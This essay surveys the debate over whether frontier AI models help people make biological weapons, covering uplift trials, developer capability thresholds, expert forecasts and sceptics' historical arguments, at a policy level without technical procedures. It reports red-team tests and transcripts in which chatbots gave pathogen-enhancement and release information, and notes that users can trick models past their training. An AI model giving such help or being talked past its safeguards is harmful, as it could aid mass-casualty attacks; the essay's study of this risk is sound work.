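# The dispute over catastrophic uplift from frontier AI models, and how to weigh a risk with little observed harm

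## What uplift means and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Most are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text. They can explain a research paper, draft an experimental plan and suggest why an experiment failed. Experts disagree about whether this help makes it substantially easier to cause mass casualties, especially with biological weapons. The first large experiment has not settled the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of its kind, in which 5.2% of novices with AI models finished the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of novices with the internet alone. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless treat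 their leading models as able to help people with modest training make known biological weapons.

The trial's result and the developers' judgment can both be true. The trial counted people who completed practical work within eight weeks using models from mid-2025, while the developers are judging what much newer models could contribute to people who intend harm. But the age of the models does not fully explain the disagreement. Anthropic had already put stricter safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as filters that block certain requests) on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It did so as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The dispute is therefore partly about facts and partly about what people mean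 by "help".

### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In an invented example, 0 of 100 people with no source of information complete a task, compared with 30 of 100 with a search engine and 33 of 100 with both a search engine and a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 3 percentage points rather than 33, because the search engine accounts for the other 30. A chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question does not by itself show uplift, since the same answer may be available in a library.

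Trials deal with this by giving a comparison group everything except the AI model. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group could search the web, watch YouTube and read discussion forums, with AI models blocked. The other had all of that plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In its own trials, Anthropic also gave the comparison group internet access, reasoning that the internet is the easiest alternative to reach. It cited the web's many contradictions, and the fact that a web page cannot respond when a reader gets stuck, as reasons to expect the group with AI models to do better.

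However, the internet is a baseline that keeps changing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that ordinary web searches now return AI-written overviews. A person who only searches the web therefore already has some AI help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, avoids this problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

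A drawback of measuring uplift from a fixed date is that it doesn't show marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources already make possible. If a company releases a model no better at biology than one anyone can already download, its uplift over the tools of 2021 may be large even though the release adds almost no marginal risk. Yet a series of releases that each add almost nothing to the one before can add up to a large change since 2021. People who quote different figures will misunderstand each other unless they state their baselines. OpenAI applies a similar test when it decides which dangers to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

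Whether a model is tested with its safeguards on also matters. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers), and Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trials. Such experiments estimate what a model can contribute, which is probably more than the public would get from the same model with its safeguards on.

### Relative and absolute uplift

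Researchers often report the result of a trial as a risk ratio, which is the success rate in the AI group divided by the success rate in the comparison group. Absolute uplift is the first rate minus the second. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it, which gives a risk ratio of 0.79 and an absolute difference of about −1.4 percentage points. Neither figure is precise, because only nine people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

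A risk ratio also doesn't show the starting probability. If a model raises one group's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and another's from 0.001% to 0.002%, the ratio is 2 in both cases. Over 100,000 attempts, the first increase would produce 1,000 additional successes on average, and the second would produce one.

It does not follow that the second doubling is harmless, because the harm per success may differ too:

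expected added harm = number of attempts × absolute uplift × harm per success

If each success in the invented 10,000 attempts kills ten people, the first doubling causes 1,000 extra deaths on average and the second causes one. But if each success in the second case kills a million people, the average rises to 100,000, with roughly a 90% chance of no extra deaths and a 10% chance of a million. Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare outcomes with very large harm. A trial with 153 participants could not detect a change from 0.001% to 0.002%, and much of the later argument is about whether such changes are real or merely conceivable.

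### Who might be helped, and at which stage

These numbers mean little without a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what route, and where AI would help.

Novices are the most numerous candidates and the furthest from success, but "novice" can mean different things. Participants in the trial had minimal laboratory experience; half came from biological fields, and 18% from the humanities or other non-scientific disciplines. OpenAI's framework uses the term for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who is arguably more capable than some of those participants. A small effect in the trial therefore applies to OpenAI's novices only with some adjustment.

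Trained scientists need less help, and any help a model gives them should be compared with what they could get from colleagues and the specialist literature. They mostly lack a motive. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use such a weapon. But in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That description is the company's own, and work that fits it is still some way from producing a weapon.

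Organized groups can pool money, members and time. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It might have killed far more if it had not handled the release badly. States already have laboratories and staff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state has little use for a model that teaches basic technique, but it might gain from one that can do the work of specialists it cannot hire. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

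Any of these actors would have to go through the same broad stages: forming the intent, planning, obtaining materials, production and release. AI may not help equally at each. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about people who have the intent but have mostly been harmless so far because they lack the ability. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive supplies as a real but "not absolute" barrier, and Anthropic argues that cheaper and more standardized biotechnology has already lowered it. Release gets less study. Most evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through design and production, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

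If a determined actor has a one in ten chance of success at each of the four stages after intent, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A model that doubles the chance of success at production, from 10% to 20%, also doubles the chance of a completed attack, to two in 10,000. The relative increase is the same in both cases, but the absolute increase falls from ten percentage points at production to 0.01 percentage points for the whole attack. One side can therefore fairly say that help in the laboratory doubles the risk, and the other that it barely changes it. Real stages are unlikely to be independent, since a group competent enough to manage production is probably better than average at the rest, and that would make the final figures larger.

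### What the capability thresholds say

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the level called High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help they would not otherwise have had, and the baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

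A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable in severity to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. It also reaches Critical if, connected to tools and equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

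These definitions date from April 2025 and may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still using the levels on 30 October, when it classed GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations, as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry.

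Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons. In September 2026 it described a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", chemical or biological. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, defines this more broadly, as help to create, obtain and deploy such weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the policy from April 2026, adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

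The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model meets it if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits their development. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier text referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*; under the new text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new test is also harder to meet, because a model can assist a capable team long before it can replace the team's best member. In September, Anthropic judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

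High and CB-1 are similar thresholds, and neither specifies a success rate. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes High for leaving it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. At the upper level, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its next model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have counted as reaching it. These complaints are fair, and they are directly relevant to the figures of 5.2% and 6.6%. When a threshold requires "meaningful" help but gives no number, a developer can say that a model has crossed it and a critic can say that the best trial found no effect, without either misreading the evidence.

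### Three positions

Some experts think the danger has already risen. They argue that a lack of expertise used to limit attackers, that current models now supply it, and that trials of older models understate the change. Others think the warnings go beyond the evidence, since novices in the laboratory have gained little or no measurable benefit from models, practical skill and materials are still obstacles, and no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. A third group takes no position on the size of the effect, but argues that developers and governments should take precautions before anyone has proof, because waiting for proof could mean waiting until a catastrophe has happened.

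The first two camps disagree mainly about facts: how far results from mid-2025 models and harmless practice tasks apply to present models and real attackers, whether a small average effect can coexist with a large change in the rarest and worst cases, and how reassuring the small number of past attacks should be. The third camp disagrees with the second about how to decide, particularly about how much hindrance to legitimate biology is acceptable to protect against a harm that nobody has observed. All three would also have to say which experimental results or events would change their minds.

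## The view that the danger has already risen

Few people have both the ability to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. Experts who think the danger has already risen believe that this has prevented attacks, and that AI is now giving the ability to people who have the desire. Amodei sets out the argument at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He pictures someone able to release a plague as a resourceful molecular biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" may have the motive but lacks the discipline and training. He writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

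The argument has five premises:

1. Few people have both the skill and the wish to kill many others.
2. AI supplies the skill to people who have the wish.
3. Millions of people have access to AI.
4. A single success may be enough for a catastrophe.
5. The models keep getting better.

All five are at least partly empirical, but some have better evidence than others. The second matters most, because wide access to AI adds little danger if AI does not supply the missing skill.

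### Skill and intent

Amodei thinks the people most able to carry out an attack may be the least likely to want to. He names some exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. He also concedes that many terrorists are fairly well educated. He answers that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, whether or not most people who want to try are.

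The argument doesn't need ability and intent to be negatively correlated. Suppose among a billion adults, one in 10,000 could make a weapon and one in a million would want to. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If everyone gained the ability, that number would be 1,000. The first premise is fairly safe because it requires only that both traits are rare. But nobody knows how many people want to make a weapon, and the rarity of attacks by trained biologists suggests the number is small.

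Amodei writes that the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use a model even if it could help them. A biological weapon may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. Making one could take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience. He adds that killers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift. He still calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists do spend a long time preparing. Copying may explain why a feasible method goes unused for years, but it also suggests that one widely reported attack could prompt others.

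### Does AI supply the missing skill?

Amodei is less worried about models reciting facts than about coaching. He fears that a model could guide a person of average ability through a long process and help whenever something went wrong, as technical support does for someone with a broken computer. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting an assembled answer and trying, probably without success, to find the pieces oneself.

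According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He doesn't say what counted as success. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from the same period and found no benefit, with a confidence interval that includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two results conflict only if the tasks were comparable. A model that helps with planning, for instance, may not help with laboratory work.

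Sceptics usually explain such a gap by tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues and that is hard to pass on in writing. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea and so create "a false sense of security". They break practical skill down into what they call elements of success, such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. A model can describe each of these in words, so the knowledge involved is no longer tacit.

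Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 without scientific training, using information he found online. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on their paper, points out that he could not simply follow written instructions, but had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the manipulations used in research on animal viruses. They then talked with three models from 2024, judged the technical guidance accurate, and concluded that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

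The Breivik case shows that a determined amateur can acquire practical skill without a teacher. It gives little indication of how many others tried and failed, and skill with explosives may not transfer to living material. Breivik also managed with the internet alone. If that was enough, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assessments assume, but the uplift from AI may be smaller too. Brent and McKelvey could answer that he was exceptionally persistent and that a model would let less persistent people get as far. Their conversations with models can't settle this, because they tested whether the models give accurate instructions, not whether a novice could carry them out.

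David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, came to a similar worry after an AI company hired him in the summer of 2025 to test a chatbot before its release. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the chatbot explained how to make a known pathogen more dangerous and how to release it. Relman was especially disturbed that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", as quoted in Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. The company made some changes, which he thought insufficient.

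That remark is relevant to novices, who often fail because they don't know what to ask. But Relman could judge the answers because he is an expert, and a novice might miss a serious mistake in them. Alex Sanderford, who leads safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, responded to the report by saying there is "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. OpenAI likewise denied that such expert testing shows a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to do harm. Both companies treat their leading models as able to help people with modest training, so their replies can only be about these particular exchanges, not the models' general abilities.

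Expert testimony and a plausible mechanism support the second premise, but there is little direct measurement of people doing the work. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested".

### Access, contagion and better models

Millions of people use chatbots, but whether millions can get dangerous help from them depends on the safeguards. *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, by Dance, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had given him information about causing biological harm, and that he withheld others as too dangerous. The transcripts suggest that worrying answers got past the safeguards of widely available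 products, but they are weaker evidence about what a novice could do with those answers. Amodei accepts that users can trick any model into ignoring its training, so Anthropic adds a separate filter. He notes that some companies don't, and that nothing requires those that do to keep theirs.

The scientists Anthropic blocked in September 2026 are some evidence that people seek such help in earnest. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in all five cases users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Because these users already had training, the cases support a secondary worry of Amodei's, that AI will let people with expertise do greater damage, more than his main worry about unskilled loners.

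The fourth premise depends on contagion. Amodei writes that even if the motive for mass murder is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". A contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organize quickly on a large scale. None of the attacks he lists used a contagious agent, and the anthrax letters killed five people. A "success" in this argument must therefore mean starting a large epidemic, which is much harder than hurting someone with a biological agent. Epidemics have killed millions of people, but the claim that a small group could start one on purpose is an inference.

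Access matters so much to this side because the risk depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. In an invented case with ten attempts a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic, the risk is about 0.1% a year. If AI triples the chance of success and also leads ten times as many people to try, the risk rises to about 3% a year, or roughly 26% over a decade. A laboratory trial could at best detect the tripling, because everyone in it has already agreed to try. Amodei reasons the same way, without the numbers, when he adds up the risk across "millions of people and a few years of time". He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, and says he would bet against it.

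The last of the five premises has the best support. Scores on biology tests have risen faster than most specialists expected, and models are also learning to use other software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can operate programs as well as answer questions. The agents managed the first steps of using specialized biological tools, which could reduce the expertise needed to use them. At a January 2026 meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants said that chatbots lower barriers for a wider range of people, while others worried that specialized tools may increase what sophisticated actors can do. Test scores don't measure how much practical skill a user gains, but their rise means that reassuring trial results go out of date quickly.

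### What forecasters expect

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to collect and improve predictions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then on the assumption that AI had reached various capabilities. The institute's own summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians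 for the experts:

| Assumption | Median annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

An annual probability of 0.3% means one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% means one about every 67. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The more hopeful figure of 0.4% depends on demanding conditions. Developers would have to keep the inner workings of frontier models private and protect them against manipulation, and major economies would have to require DNA suppliers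 to check both customers and orders.

These forecasts don't show that the risk is now 1.5%. The respondents gave that figure on the assumption that AI had passed a hard test, which most of them thought was years away. Someone imagining that is likely to imagine AI that is better at much else too, so the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects more than the effect of that one ability. Some might also have given a lower figure if they had known how soon a model would pass.

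The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 people by the institute. The median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The event included epidemics from laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even the baseline isn't an estimate of the risk of terrorism alone. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

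Surveys of this kind show what informed people believe and which developments would make them more worried, but not whether their beliefs are accurate. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and a 98.5% chance if it is 1.5%, so it would take many uneventful years to tell the two forecasts apart.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model based on historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. It concludes that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and if a study of the operational side of an attack also found significant help. That increase would amount to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of around two million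 deaths per epidemic. The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumed size of the epidemic as on AI's effect. Critics can see and change each of the model's assumptions, which they could not do with a bare forecast.

### Are the experts a worried sample?

Critics can object that these experts were already worried. People who expect a biological catastrophe are more likely to take up biosecurity and attend its workshops, and the institute recruited partly from such workshops. Dance describes Esvelt as "known in his field as something of a Cassandra". The field is also small. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks Esvelt and Brent in its acknowledgements, as well as Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, who helped run a survey for it. The experts' conclusions may still be right, but ten experts who have learned the same threat model from one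 another provide less evidence than ten who arrived at it separately.

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their record on other subjects, gave similar answers. Selection may explain why Relman and Esvelt looked for dangerous answers, but not why they found them. Anthropic's concern also costs the company money, since Amodei puts its biological filters at close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

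The reply succeeds only in part, because the superforecasters considered the same scenarios as the experts and may have taken on the assumptions built into them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did, though only 14 specialists answered the first survey and seven the last. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the forecast risk than on its direction, since both groups in the 2025 study expected the risk to rise with the models' abilities. Even some experts who see little danger in present chatbots expect that to change. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the chatbots' net effect on biosecurity risk relatively limited so far, according to *New York Times*, a Greek summary on enikos.gr of that newspaper's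 September 2026 analysis. The analysis predicts more danger from models trained directly on genetic data.

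## The view that the warnings outrun the evidence

Sceptics object that the warnings describe whole attacks, while the evidence covers only small parts of one, and that even there models have added little to what people can already do with the internet. Few of them deny that AI could one day make a biological attack easier. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) made the sceptics' case in detail in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which reviewed the public research and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk.

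### What the early studies had shown

Peppin and colleagues examined two ways in which AI might raise the risk. A chatbot might help someone gather information and plan an attack. Or someone might use a specialized biological tool, an AI system trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, to design a harmful agent or make an existing one more dangerous.

They found four studies on chatbots. In the first, from 2023, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group used the internet alone, so the study could not show uplift. RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to teams that had either internet access alone or internet access and a language model, and scored their plans. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half of whom had doctorates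 in biology. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was significant.

This is weak evidence for either side. Studies of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, and three of the four used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, since their own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

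Their stronger argument, which doesn't depend on these results, is that information matters mostly at an early stage, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a means of release. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study linking better information from a chatbot to success at any later stage. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

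Peppin and colleagues were similarly unimpressed by biological AI tools. Several studies had found that protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold were less useful in drug design than structures measured by experiment. Good training data are expensive and often proprietary, which should slow progress. The tools also take expertise to use, so they thought the risk lay mainly with states and other sophisticated users, who would still have to make and test the software's designs in a laboratory.

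### How the verdict has aged

The review mostly covers models from 2023 and 2024. In the version published in 2025, Peppin and colleagues noted that OpenAI now judged that its deep research system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. They also discussed help with laboratory troubleshooting as a possible source of risk, but had found few studies on it.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* has since reported that leading virologists averaged 22% on SecureBio's written test of troubleshooting, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices using models scored 28%, better than the virologists but far below the models alone. Much of the knowledge in a model evidently doesn't reach inexperienced users.

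In Anthropic's own trials, biologists with doctorates worked faster and wrote better experimental protocols with its models than with the internet alone. Yet every protocol contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said that people with advanced degrees might gain more from AI than beginners would.

After these results, the review's verdict holds only in part. The claim that chatbots add nothing beyond what the internet offers is no longer safe, at least for trained people working on paper. For novices in a laboratory, the trial by Hong and colleagues supports the sceptics, though only for models from mid-2025. Luca Righetti, a senior author of that trial, cautions against dismissing the fact that any novices succeeded. Peppin and colleagues allowed for such changes, writing that it would be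 "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of AI-enabled harm. They recommended closer study of models built for biology and of the whole path to an attack.

### What a claim of added risk must show

The sceptics' standard of proof comes largely from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper is about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. Its method for assessing marginal risk applies to other models too, and has six steps:

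1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources. A lone novice and a state laboratory need separate analyses.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Estimate how much danger the same people pose without the model.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** In biology these include controls on materials and on DNA synthesis equipment. The analysis should also say how well they work.
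4. **Show the marginal risk.** Give evidence that the model adds something to existing tools, and that existing defences would not stop the added threat.
5. **Consider new defences.** Ask how easily society could respond, including with AI.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, a conclusion may depend on how fast models improve or how quickly attackers adopt them.

A randomized trial in which the AI group did clearly better would provide the comparison the fourth step requires. Even then, someone would have to show that the better-informed novice could get the materials, and that cheap new checks on suppliers wouldn't remove the advantage.

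Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and others in 2023, clearly met only the first step, naming the threat as untrained individuals making pandemic pathogens. It did not estimate what such people could do without AI or compare the model's help with information already online. It discussed some existing obstacles but left out others, such as controls on raw materials. Kapoor and colleagues add that these gaps don't make a study wrong, but that a study with them can't establish an increase in risk on its own.

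The test is demanding, but a claim can pass it. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had considerably increased the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, but that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. However, their evidence on images included real victims, and nobody wants to learn about the risk of epidemics from real victims.

Experiments cannot fully fill the gap either. Making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to test the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to Hindustan Times, the team did not make any of the sequences to test whether they worked, after a warning that others might interpret this as weapons development. A claim can therefore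 fail at the fourth step because the risk is small, or because nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would reveal it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits and can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Lessons from past weapons programmes

For the later stages of an attack, sceptics rely mainly on history. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has collected oral histories of cold war weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued from the American and Soviet programmes that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon.

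Her clearest example, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce the weapon from these. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside them on site to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took another three years. The effort lasted five years and produced a weapon that differed from the original. Producing the Soviet smallpox weapon also required having its designers on site.

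Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that many analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. Some skills are so habitual that the person who has them doesn't know they matter. A team can also have knowledge that no single member has, and lose it when the team breaks up. Other knowledge lies in how an organization divides and manages its work. If she is right, breaking practical skill into elements that a model can put into words, as Brent and McKelvey do, cannot remove the barrier, because some of that skill can't be put into words.

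Most secret groups also start with little relevant expertise, and their precautions against discovery make it harder to learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Aum Shinrikyo, Iraq and the Soviet Union as evidence that the prospect of an inspection or police raid can make a programme halt work, move equipment or destroy some of its stocks. Aum Shinrikyo's botched release of sarin on the subway also shows that a group can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult's members "didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how". Sarin is a chemical weapon, so the attack is better evidence about planning and organization than about biology.

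An obvious reply is that none of these programmes had an adviser who could answer questions at any hour. Unlike the protocols sent to Stepnogorsk, a chatbot can respond when something goes wrong, so it may provide some of the help the visiting scientists gave. It could also have helped Aum with planning, which requires no laboratory skill.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who need a model's help are poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give them hands-on skill or adapt a method to their laboratory. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent "is not as simple as" putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Experiments fail, and the worker has to find out why before trying again.

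The point about bad advice will weaken as models improve. Joe Torres, who co-authored the laboratory trial, has said that newer models seem less prone to one kind of plausible mistake than those his team tested. A failed experiment can also alert a novice to bad advice, though it uses up time and materials. The need for practice is likely to last longer, because more accurate text does not by itself give anyone manual skill. Laboratory trials, unlike historical cases, can test how much practice a motivated person needs with a good adviser.

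The Soviet cases are also limited because the factories were trying to produce military weapons, which required processing and scaling up. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic with a contagious agent might need far less of it, although smallpox is contagious and its production still ran into trouble. The Soviet Union also got its weapons eventually. Its experience is good evidence that written instructions were not enough and that the work was slow, but it doesn't show that a small group with modern equipment and a capable model would fail.

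### Why trained biologists rarely attack

If a lack of skill were the main thing preventing attacks, attacks should have increased as more people acquired the skill. More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, with nearly 10,000 new American doctorates a year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Batalis's point about skill and motive implies that intent is scarcer than ability. Manheim says more bluntly that "most people don't want to do terrorism". On this view, spreading the skill would add fewer attackers than the warnings suggest.

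The argument is good against anyone who thinks ability alone leads to attacks, but weaker against Amodei, who expects people with long training and promising careers to be unusually unlikely to attack. If he is right, the restraint of people with doctorates is little evidence of how everyone else would behave.

A doctorate in biology is also a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, since most biologists work on other things. If the estimate of 30,000 capable people is right, a group that small could go decades without producing an attacker, even if many attackers would emerge once millions had the same ability. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody has shown that AI gives millions of people this ability, but that argument relies on the evidence about skill rather than the behaviour of trained biologists.

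### Where the defences belong

Even a sceptic who expects models to give some help may doubt that restricting them is the best response. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework, argue that the main defences should be outside the model, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. In their example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief. Refusing too many requests obstructs honest users, while a more permissive model lets a criminal split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters and secure browsers work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

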